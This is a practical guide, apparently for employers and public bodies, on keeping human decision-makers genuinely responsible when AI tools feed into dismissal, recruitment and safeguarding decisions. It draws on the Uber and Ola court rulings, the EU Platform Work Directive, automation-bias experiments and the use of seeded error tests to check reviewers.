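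Employers should keep these records with the case file even if nobody asks for them. In *Alom*, the employer left the script out of its original list of documents, and Mr Alom got it only after making an application. Irwin Mitchell says his suspicion of the late disclosure was unsurprising. A deleted chat could look worse, because the employer could not prove its contents were harmless.

Disciplinary files, like safeguarding files, should stay out of public AI tools. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard cites a 2026 decision in which the Upper Tribunal, a senior court that hears appeals, warned that uploading confidential or privileged material to an open tool such as ChatGPT effectively makes that material public.

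### When ChatGPT wrote the dismissal email

An Australian case from 2025 shows that an employer gains little by blaming the software for its wording. *Dismissed by ChatGPT* (Clifford, 2025) summarises the case, *Hayley Lord v Millet Hospitality Geelong*, which went to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The employer had to consult Ms Lord, a housekeeping supervisor, before finally deciding whether to make her redundant, which means dismissing her because it no longer needed her job.

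The owner, Mr Wu, sent the employee an email written with ChatGPT. It announced a "difficult decision to remove" her position from 26 June 2025, then offered to discuss other roles "before any final steps". If she did not reply by a set date, the employer would go ahead as planned. Mr Wu later argued that he had not meant to announce a final decision. He said that English was not his first language and that the email did not necessarily convey his true meaning.

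Commissioner Redford held that the email showed Mr Wu had already decided. He ruled the dismissal unfair and awarded Ms Lord the pay and pension contributions she would have received if the employer had followed the proper procedure. Neither the size of the business nor its lack of HR staff excused Mr Wu's failure to speak to her face to face, which fell short of "basic decency".

ChatGPT probably wasn't the main cause. If Mr Wu had talked to Ms Lord first, a clumsy email would have mattered much less, and plenty of managers have written similar emails unaided. The ruling shows that a person who sends AI-written text is responsible for its ordinary meaning. It doesn't cover whether a manager may let AI judge misconduct, and neither does *Alom*, which concerned a script that people had written.

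### The Uber and Ola judgments

Dutch courts have looked more directly at software's part in ending someone's work. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported them. The drivers relied on data protection law, which gave them rights over automated decisions without their having to prove they were employees.

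The first case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, an account of the earlier proceedings, Uber alleged that some drivers had posed as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and that others had manipulated the app to spot expensive rides before accepting them.

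BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's account that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider other facts besides the software's information. On paper, this is stronger than many employers' procedures, because it involves two people and requires them to look beyond the alert.

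The court was not persuaded in the case of three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had based those decisions solely on automated processing, because it had not shown that the human part was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in words that TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes. The evidence had several gaps:

- Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions.
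- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.
- The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team, based in Krakow, spoke to a blocked driver before making a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account. The court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough.

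Uber failed because it could not show what its staff in Krakow had done, although the court did not find that they had done nothing. According to TaxiPoint, Uber told TechCrunch that it had robust processes with meaningful human review, and that a lower court had accepted this. The two courts' different conclusions suggest that much depends on the evidence an employer can produce about a particular case, since a protocol that tells staff to consider other facts does not prove that they did so.

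A hearing is useful evidence of human involvement because it leaves a record of a decision-maker receiving information that the software did not have. It also gives the accused person a chance to correct a mistake. An employer could still stage a hearing after making up its mind, so a hearing alone does not prove human involvement. But it is hard to see how Uber's staff could have ruled out an innocent explanation without asking the drivers for one.

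### What the companies had to explain

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a Dutch legal commentary (Metikoš, 2023), reports that the court also required the companies to disclose the factors they considered in automated decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision, so a statement such as "We detected fraudulent activity" would clearly not be enough.

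The other two cases extended this beyond dismissal. Uber had to explain how it used automated decisions to set prices and allocate work. Ola had to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". Both companies argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that refusing all information was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could give a partial explanation and still protect their secrets.

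The drivers won the order but still did not get an explanation. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already found inadequate, but nothing meaningful about the automated part. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business model.

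Metikoš welcomes the duty to explain but objects that the court applied it only to solely automated decisions. If a person dismisses a driver after reading a high fraud score, the driver may therefore have less right to learn how the score works than if the software had dismissed them, even though the score may have mattered just as much. He notes that the Austrian regulator has interpreted the same provision more broadly.

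British employees are better protected from this problem, because a fair hearing requires the employer to tell them the case against them, whether or not a human made the decision. If a fraud score is part of the evidence, the employer should disclose it and explain what produced it. An employer that cannot do this should rely instead on the underlying records, such as the expense claims that triggered the alert.

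### The 2026 fine

The Dutch data protection regulator's €825 million fine against Uber concerned different decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says that the software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found no human intervention at all, whereas in the 2023 case Uber had described a human review but failed to prove that it was meaningful.

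The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The fine therefore does not show how Uber treats drivers now. Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and chances to dispute decisions, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

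Temporary suspensions counted. A driver whose account is blocked for a week earns nothing from it that week, even if Uber later clears them. An employer that lets software suspend shift workers during an investigation could do similar harm before any hearing.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union has since added a requirement for a human decision to employment law through the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers the about 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so workers will not get most of the benefit until their state passes legislation.

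Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Unlike the law the Uber drivers used, this rule has no exception for a worker who consents to automation. The directive then adds protections for the worker:

- The platform must give written reasons for restricting, suspending or ending an account, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect.
- The worker can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority to do so.
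- The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

The right to an explanation covers decisions that an automated system made or supported. This largely closes the gap that Metikoš identified. The driver whom Uber interviewed would have a right to an explanation even though a person was involved in the decision.

The directive also protects the people who oversee the software. Platforms must employ enough of them, give them the training and authority to override automated decisions, and not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing that job. Under many policies, agreeing with the software is safer for a manager's career. A manager who reinstates a driver whom the software flagged will be blamed if the driver turns out to have committed fraud, while a wrongful dismissal may never be traced back to a manager who agreed with the software.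 A British employer could adopt the same protection in its own disciplinary policy without waiting for a law.

How much the human decision will help workers depends on how platforms apply it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform later cleared them. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, so they cannot give an error rate for European platforms, but they suggest that a reviewer who approved almost every deactivation would approve many mistakes.

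Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) reported two days later. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, including Sweden and Bulgaria, had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, among them Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

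The European Commission can take states that miss the directive's deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, but this will not restore a courier's account. Workers generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. In most of the EU, a driver whose account is deactivated this month will therefore still have to rely mainly on the data protection rights that the Uber drivers used.

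## Naming the person who decides and giving them the means to decide

Uber told a Dutch court that two of its staff took the final decision on each driver, but it could not show what qualified them or what they had done. An organisation can avoid this problem by settling, before the first case, who will take each decision and what that person will record. It must also give that person the means to disagree with the software, or they could be blamed for a decision they had no real power to change.

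### From a list of decisions to a name in the file

The organisation should start by listing its decisions rather than its software, because a list of software will miss some decisions. A disciplinary list might include whether to investigate, whether to suspend the employee, whether there is a case to answer, whether the evidence proves the allegation, which sanction to impose and whether to allow an appeal. A recruitment list should include the choice of job requirements and every stage at which someone can reject an applicant.

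The next step is to record every AI output that reaches each decision. This means tracing documents back to whoever made them, because people pass AI text on to others. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he had an AI tool summarise candidates' interview answers, then put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. A full transcript existed, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them". A hiring manager who receives such a file may honestly believe that AI played no part. The ICO's policy for its own staff requires an inventory of the AI functions they can use. This is a good start, but an employer also needs to record which decisions the outputs reach.

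Each decision gets one named decision-maker, not a group label such as "HR" or "the panel". If three governors decide together, the record can list the chair as the person who writes up and defends the panel's reasons, and show whether anyone disagreed. If five recruiters share a sift, the record can list each recruiter against the applications they read.

Every tool also needs a system owner, and one senior officer should be accountable for the whole arrangement. The ICO divides the work in a similar way. A "product owner" monitors each tool and must ensure that staff can pause or stop its AI functions if something goes wrong. A sponsor, likely a director or another senior leader, oversees regular reviews of the tool's costs and benefits. The ICO's policy allows either a role or a board to hold overall accountability for AI. A single person is better, because board members can each blame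 the others. The senior officer also has to solve problems that the decision-maker and system owner cannot, such as a recruitment sift that needs 500 hours of reading when the budget covers 70.

| Person | Answers for | Does not answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Reading the evidence, reaching the outcome and giving the reasons | A fault in the tool that the evidence would not have revealed |
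| System owner | Choosing, testing and monitoring the tool, warning users about its known errors and switching it off if necessary | The outcome of an individual case |
| Senior officer | The decision to use AI for this purpose, and the staff, deadlines and authority that go with it | Careless reading by someone who had the time and means to do it properly |

The ICO's *Policies and procedures*, a chapter of its guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions, also recommends setting out the reporting lines between such roles. A decision-maker who spots a strange output should know who to contact.

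The decision-maker's name should go into the case record when the case opens. A name in a policy document goes out of date when that person changes jobs, and naming someone only after a complaint looks like a search for someone to blame. The named person should confirm that they have accepted responsibility for the decision. Otherwise, a manager can arrive at a hearing thinking that HR will decide, while the HR adviser thinks the manager will.

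### A short record of the decision

The decision-maker should fill in a form like this one on the day of the decision.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Decision | What you decided, your name, the date and the time |
| Evidence read | Each document you opened, and which pages if you did not read all of it |
| AI output seen | The tool, what it produced, and whether you saw this before or after reading the evidence |
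| Own reasons | Two or three sentences that would make sense to the person affected, without mentioning a score |
| Departure from the AI output | Anything in it that you rejected or gave no weight to, and why; otherwise "none" |

Writing the reasons for a disciplinary decision should take a few minutes. In a large sift, one line per applicant is more realistic, such as "No experience of managing a budget, which the job requires; read CV and answers". The decision-maker should write the reasons without AI, since a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for almost any outcome.

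The decision-maker records their reasons on the form whether or not they agreed with the software, because agreeing would always be less work if only overrides needed an explanation.

### What the named person needs

One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she could "almost blindly" send to interview the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control, because "I am still the responsible one", but by her own description she was barely making the decision. A named person can really decide only if they have authority, competence, time, access to the original evidence and protection from any penalty for overriding the AI.

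Authority means being able to change the outcome without someone else's permission. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. If an official changes the tool's rating, someone else has to validate the change. The paper also cites a finding that officials disagreed with the tool only 3.2% of the time. The extra step may not be the cause, but it makes agreement the easier choice. An employer that wants a second signature on serious decisions should require it whichever way the decision goes.

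A competent decision-maker can do the job without the tool and knows how the tool tends to fail. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters were losing skills by relying on AI, and the problem was worst among junior staff. Someone who has never sifted applications by hand will struggle to tell whether a ranking is sensible, so new recruiters should regularly handle some cases unaided. Knowing the tool's faults also seems to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI. People adopted less of the AI's bias when they were warned that it could make errors. The diseases and images were fictitious, so participants had no expertise to draw on. An experienced manager might respond differently. With a specific warning, such as "this tool often misses part-time work", a recruiter would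 at least know what to check.

The person who decides needs to be able to check the original evidence easily, not just have permission to ask for it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A summary that links each statement to a page of the evidence is therefore likely to be more useful than one with a long explanation.

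Penalties for overriding a system are often informal. A manager may question every override but never ask why someone agreed with the system. Speed targets also discourage overrides, because disagreeing usually takes longer. An employer's policy should forbid such penalties, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does for the people who oversee platforms' software. The policy should also treat a wrong override no more harshly than a wrong agreement.

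A decision-maker who lacks any of these things should be able to hand the decision back. If they write to the senior officer that they have not had time to read the witness statements, for example, the officer should postpone the decision or appoint a different decision-maker. If the officer insists on going ahead, the case record should include that instruction.

### Working out how much time a review needs

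The ICO's recruitment example involves a company with around 10,000 applications. At three minutes each, reading them would take 500 hours, or about 14 weeks for one person working 35 hours a week. At ten seconds each, it would take about 28 hours.

| Time per application | Total for one person | What the reviewer could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 28 hours, or 4 working days | See the score and the latest job title, then click |
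| 1 minute | 167 hours, or nearly 5 weeks | Look through the CV for two or three essential requirements |
| 3 minutes | 500 hours, or about 14 weeks | Read a two-page CV, compare it with the requirements and write a one-line reason |

The last column is an estimate, so an employer should time a few of its own recruiters on real applications. In ten seconds, nobody can read a CV and weigh it against a score, so the reviewer can only approve what the software produced. A minute is enough to catch an obvious mistake, such as a qualified nurse whom the software has marked as unqualified, but probably not to notice that someone gained the right experience in an unusual job.

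One recruiter with two weeks for the sift has 70 hours, or about 25 seconds per application. The employer would need seven people doing nothing else to allow three minutes each in the same two weeks. An employer that will not pay for this could ask fewer people to apply, or openly let software decide and offer applicants the legal safeguards, but it should not promise that a person reviews every application.

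Reading time also needs calculating for single cases. Forty pages of witness statements at two minutes a page take 80 minutes, so a hearing chair with half an hour free beforehand will either skim them or rely on a summary. The senior officer can prevent that by booking the reading time in the chair's diary when arranging the hearing.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

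One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout and misled them. The managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Early newspaper headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

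Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver.

Elish objects that attention stopped at these people, but she does not claim that they did nothing wrong. The operators did shut off the pumps, and the backup driver was looking down just before the crash. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often it happens.

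A recruiter with 25 seconds per application, an unexplained score and a daily target is in much the same position. If she approves an unlawful rejection, her employer can truthfully say that she failed to review it properly, and naming her in the file makes this easier. An organisation that names decision-makers without meeting the conditions could therefore leave its staff worse off than before.

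Dividing the duties helps because it makes an investigator ask who could have prevented each failure.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The tool marked down applicants with career breaks | The system owner, by testing for it |
| The recruiter had 25 seconds per application | The senior officer, by providing more staff or more time |
| The recruiter had enough time but never opened the CV | The recruiter |
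| The supplier changed the tool without telling anyone | The supplier, if the contract required notice; otherwise the system owner, by insisting on that term |

In the Victorian case, anyone asking the same question would have to look beyond the manager who signed off the court report to the senior officials who had left ChatGPT without a system owner.

Dividing responsibility works less well with suppliers, because the employer remains legally responsible and, according to the ICO, has to check that the supplier has taken the necessary steps. A contract can require the supplier to fix a fault or pay for it, but a rejected applicant's complaint is still against the employer.

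Some failures also cannot be assigned to any single role. Elish explains that under aviation rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed. A software supplier can similarly shift responsibility to the reviewer by stating in the manual that a person must review every output. But a tool that passes its tests and a competent reviewer may still make bad decisions together. The senior officer should be accountable for their combined performance and have the system owner test it by giving real reviewers cases with known answers.

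The hardest problem is that senior people usually decide who investigates. If a director set an impossible deadline, investigators who report to the director are unlikely to dwell on it, so someone outside that chain of command should lead the inquiry. An employer should also find out how a bad decision happened before it starts disciplinary action against the person who took it. Elish thinks operators are most likely to take the blame straight after a highly publicised accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a machine that gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one. By then, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame.

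### Choosing how people review AI output

Organisations can also change what information people see, or the order in which they see it. The most common proposal is for people to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's.

Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three invented criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half gave their own judgement before seeing an AI's assessment, and half gave it afterwards. The AI was right in the first two cases and contradicted the evidence in the third. Everyone could also confirm or change the AI's assessment. The table shows how many people were right in the third case.

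| Judgement in the case where the AI was wrong | Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| The person's answer when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the wrong assessment. Many then abandoned a correct answer, and the remaining difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced the same pattern.

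Few people simply accepted the AI's wrong assessment, but it led others to hedge. Of the 74 who had judged first, ten ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium". A hearing chair might similarly give a warning to an employee whom the evidence clears, because the software suggested dismissal and a warning feels like a safe compromise.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer may help more when people are confident in that view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that when people's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's, the least confident switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers did this analysis after seeing the data. If the pattern holds at work, a first view formed in ten seconds will give little protection against deferring to the AI.

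Judging before seeing the AI's assessment can also lead to worse decisions. In Agudo's first experiment, people who saw the assessment early did better in the two cases where it was right, although this advantage disappeared in the second experiment. The child protection teams in Douglas County judged first, so they may have lost some of the benefit of their risk score in the same way.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestions for replacing high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. They may also fail when more is at stake. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with 373 people in which three such methods did not reduce the effect of biased AI recommendations on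 psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

Another proposal is to make reviewers write down their reasons. The closest test is Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. People given no help followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The groups of 30 may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Replying to a pop-up is also different from justifying a dismissal to the person who will lose their job.

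The "own reasons" entry on the form is worth having because it gives the person affected reasons to challenge and an appeal manager reasons to examine, although the evidence does not show that it will make anyone think more carefully.

There is even less direct evidence for group discussion. In Larimer County, where teams discussed each referral, the researchers could not show that larger teams prevented more harm. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, use AI for a second opinion and send disagreements to another person or a committee, but they did not test this. A group can notice what one person missed, but its most senior member may sway the rest, and it takes up several people's time. Group discussion is probably best kept for disagreements and serious outcomes, with one named person accountable for the result.

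The last option is to give reviewers evidence without a score or a suggested outcome. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested a weaker version of this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to an invented crisis line and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some participants saw a direct recommendation, such as calling the police, while others saw only a flag saying that the software had identified a risk of violence.

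When a biased AI made direct recommendations, the odds that clinicians would call the police were about 50% higher for African-American men than for White men, and for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Clinicians without AI showed no such bias. Those who saw flags from the same biased AI showed no clear bias either, although the margin of error for African-American men was wide enough to include the gap that the direct recommendations produced. The biased flags had little effect on decisions. Ignoring flags prevents harm from a bad tool but also loses the benefit of a good one, though clinicians did take some notice of flags from an unbiased AI.

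A flag is still a recommendation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people saw an AI's explanation without any recommendation, and those who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from this than others did. The recruiters in the Philippines who assessed AI-led interviews themselves also seem to have chosen well, but nobody compared them with recruiters who received an AI verdict.

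For a disciplinary finding, the chair should read the evidence and write down a provisional view before looking at any AI output. If the output then changes the chair's mind, another manager should read the evidence that prompted the change. This follows the suggestion by Agudo and colleagues, and adds little work because it applies only when someone's view changes. A council with a well-tested risk score may reasonably show it earlier. In a large sift, the time spent on each application probably matters more than when the reviewer sees the AI output.

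### An invented case: an allegation against a teaching assistant

This case is invented, but its division of roles follows common practice in English schools. A nine-year-old girl tells her teacher that Mr Hale, a teaching assistant, grabbed her arm and shook her in a corridor. If this is true, he may have harmed a child and broken the staff code of conduct, so the allegation is both a safeguarding and a conduct matter. The teacher tells the headteacher, Ms Osei, who handles allegations against staff. If the allegation had been about Ms Osei, the teacher would have gone to the chair of governors.

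The school belongs to a trust that runs several schools. Its record system has an AI feature that summarises earlier concerns about a member of staff, and its investigating officers use AI to transcribe interviews.

| Decision | Who decides | AI output that reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to refer the allegation to the council | Ms Osei | Summary of earlier concerns |
| Whether Mr Hale may work with pupils in the meantime | Ms Osei, after advice from the council and HR | Summary of earlier concerns |
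| Whether to open a child protection enquiry | A social work manager at the council | None from the school, because Ms Osei writes the referral herself |
| Whether to open a criminal investigation | A police officer | None from the school |
| Whether there is a disciplinary case to answer | The deputy head of another school in the trust | Interview transcripts, which the witnesses have corrected |
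| Whether the allegation is proved, and any sanction | A governor who chairs the hearing | The same transcripts |
| Whether to allow an appeal | A governor who has had no part in the case | The same transcripts |

The trust's data manager is the system owner for both tools, and its chief executive is the senior officer. The council and the police name their own decision-makers, and Ms Osei writes those names in the school's file so that everyone knows whom to ask.

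Ms Osei refers the allegation to the council the same afternoon. She then completes this record for her second decision.

| Entry | Ms Osei's record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Mr Hale will work in the office, away from pupils, until further notice. A. Osei, Tuesday, 4.15pm |
| Evidence read | The teacher's note of what the girl said; the corridor rota; both earlier entries about Mr Hale, in full |
| AI output seen | Summary stating "two previous concerns about physical contact"; seen after the teacher's note and before the earlier entries |
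| Own reasons | The girl's account is specific, and he was on duty in that corridor. Office work keeps him away from pupils, so I do not need to suspend him. |
| Departure from the AI output | I gave no weight to the second concern. The entry says that he pulled a boy out of the path of a reversing van. |

The deputy head does not interview witnesses until the police and the council confirm that this will not interfere with their work. The council may conclude that the girl is safe without deciding whether Mr Hale broke the code of conduct, so the hearing chair cannot rely on its conclusion alone. The absence of a criminal charge does not settle whether he broke the code either, because a court needs stronger proof than an employer does. The safeguarding enquiry continues even if Mr Hale resigns.

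Ms Osei separately reports the misleading summary to the data manager, who checks whether the tool has described other harmless incidents as concerns and warns the other headteachers. Ms Osei keeps the summary in the file as a record of what she saw, but gives the deputy head and the hearing chair the original entries.

If Ms Osei had suspended Mr Hale on the summary alone, she would have had to answer for not opening two short entries. If the system had not let her open them, the data manager would have had to explain why. And if the data manager had asked a year earlier for money to fix that and the chief executive had refused, the chief executive should answer for it.

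## Checking that the named person is really deciding

Ms Osei discovered that an AI summary was misleading by opening the two entries behind it. A busier headteacher might have listed both entries as read without opening them, and the record would have looked just as good. An organisation therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on its decision-makers' own accounts.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

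The easiest thing to count is how often reviewers agree with the software. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and is right 95% of the time, so 50 are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without opening a file agrees in all 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer, who corrects every error and makes none, agrees in 950, so their agreement rates differ by only five percentage points.

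| Reviewer | Agrees with the tool | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Makes no mistakes | 950 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Corrects half the errors but also overturns 25 correct recommendations | 950 | 25 | 25 | 950 |
| Overrides 50 cases at random | 950 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 905 |

The last three reviewers agree with the tool equally often, although one is always right and another is wrong about 95 times. A target such as "override at least 5% of recommendations" would therefore be a mistake, because a reviewer could meet it by picking cases at random. The ICO's advice, as summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), was that routine agreement is a warning sign when reviewers also cannot show that they genuinely assessed the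 outputs.

How often people agree with a tool means little unless you know how accurate the tool is. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed VioGén in 95% of cases. If VioGén was right 95% of the time, the officers may have caught every error, but if it was right 80% of the time, they accepted at least three-quarters of its errors.

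Complete agreement with a tool's recommendations becomes suspicious over enough cases. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, a batch of 20 recommendations has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no errors. For a batch of 100 the chance is 0.6%, so a manager who has agreed with all 100 has almost certainly approved a mistake.

### Better things to measure

Many case systems log when someone opens a document and when they record a decision, which shows roughly how long they could have spent on each file. If a hearing chair had forty pages of witness statements open for four minutes, the chair didn't read them. A long time proves less, because a file can stay open while nobody is reading it. The shortest times are more useful than the average, which a few slow cases can raise.

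**Override rates by type of case.** The managers in the ICO's hiring study weighed up the candidates the tool rated green but barely looked at those it rated red. Their overall override rate could seem acceptable even if they never overturned a red rating. An employer should break the rate down by recommendation, by reviewer and, where it lawfully holds the information, by characteristics such as sex and ethnicity.

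An override rate near zero may not be the reviewer's fault. Poland's employment service let advisers override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debt notices, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

When a supplier updates a tool, an employer can check whether its staff are following the tool or deciding for themselves. If their decisions shift as soon as the tool changes, and the cases are much the same as before, they are probably following it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that after a tool used in US immigration detention stopped recommending release in 2017, officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though it now made many more of them. Supervisors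 also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, so their review pushed decisions back towards the tool's recommendations.

Another manager can read the written reasons in a random sample of decision records, with the AI output hidden, and check whether they refer to facts in the evidence and would justify the outcome. The manager can then compare the reasons with the AI output. Reasons that merely reword the output, or that appear in the same form in many files, suggest that the named person did not think about the individual case.

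The EDPS describes an arrangement in which two people assess the same case without knowing each other's answer. This doubles the work, so most organisations could do it only for a sample of cases. Careful people also disagree when no software is involved, so the useful comparison is between disagreement rates with and without the tool.

An organisation should count how many appeals succeed, and for which kinds of decision. But most rejected applicants never complain, and a child whose referral the council closed is very unlikely to appeal. Someone should therefore also reread a random sample of the cases nobody appealed, with more drawn from the groups at highest risk. Rereading finds errors only after the decision has taken effect.

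### Planting errors to see who catches them

A seeded test gives more direct evidence than the other checks. Someone places known errors among AI outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security uses a version called Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable moments and then tells them whether they spotted each one. For automated decisions about people, the ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information.

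Suppose that reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate in the test is 20%, but with so few errors the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula gives the 95% confidence interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 11% to 33%, and even a 33% catch rate is poor. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, reviewers with a 20% catch rate correct ten of the 50 errors and miss the other 40. At three minutes a case, this takes them 50 hours. That may well be worthwhile for the ten people, but applicants told that "a human makes every decision" would expect reviewers to correct far more of the errors.

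Even if reviewers catch all 50 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be up to about 6%, because reviewers who miss 6% of errors have about a 5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of catching all 50. If there are only ten planted errors and reviewers catch them all, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

The test must also count how many correct outputs the reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. It can run entirely on copies, so that no real person is affected:

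1. Choose closed cases on which two experienced people, working without the AI output, agree about the right outcome. Remove anything that could identify the people involved, or write invented cases instead.
2. Put the copies in a separate version of the system that cannot send letters, change real records or make referrals.
3. Alter the AI output and leave the evidence alone. For example, delete from a summary the statement that a care home resident hides his tablets. Include contradictions too, and errors that the tool has made before.
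4. Mix the altered copies with correct ones. Ten reviewers could each take 50 copies, five of them altered, which at three minutes a copy takes two and a half hours.
5. Allow the same time per case as in ordinary work, and don't say which outputs are wrong.
6. Show the reviewers what they missed, and keep the results out of their appraisals.

This design tests the team rather than individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches one error out of five, the interval for their catch rate runs from 4% to 62%, which is too wide to judge them by. If reviewers differ a lot from each other, the team's interval should also be somewhat wider than the formula gives.

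The team will probably catch a higher share of errors in the test than in ordinary work. People take more care when they know they are being tested. Altering one copy in ten also makes errors twice as common as they are with the tool in the example, and the EDPS notes that vigilance declines when failures are rare. An employer could get a more realistic result by adding invented applicants to a live sift, provided that a coordinator removes them before they take anyone's interview place. A council should not do the same with referrals, because a fictional child would take a supervisor's time away from a real one.

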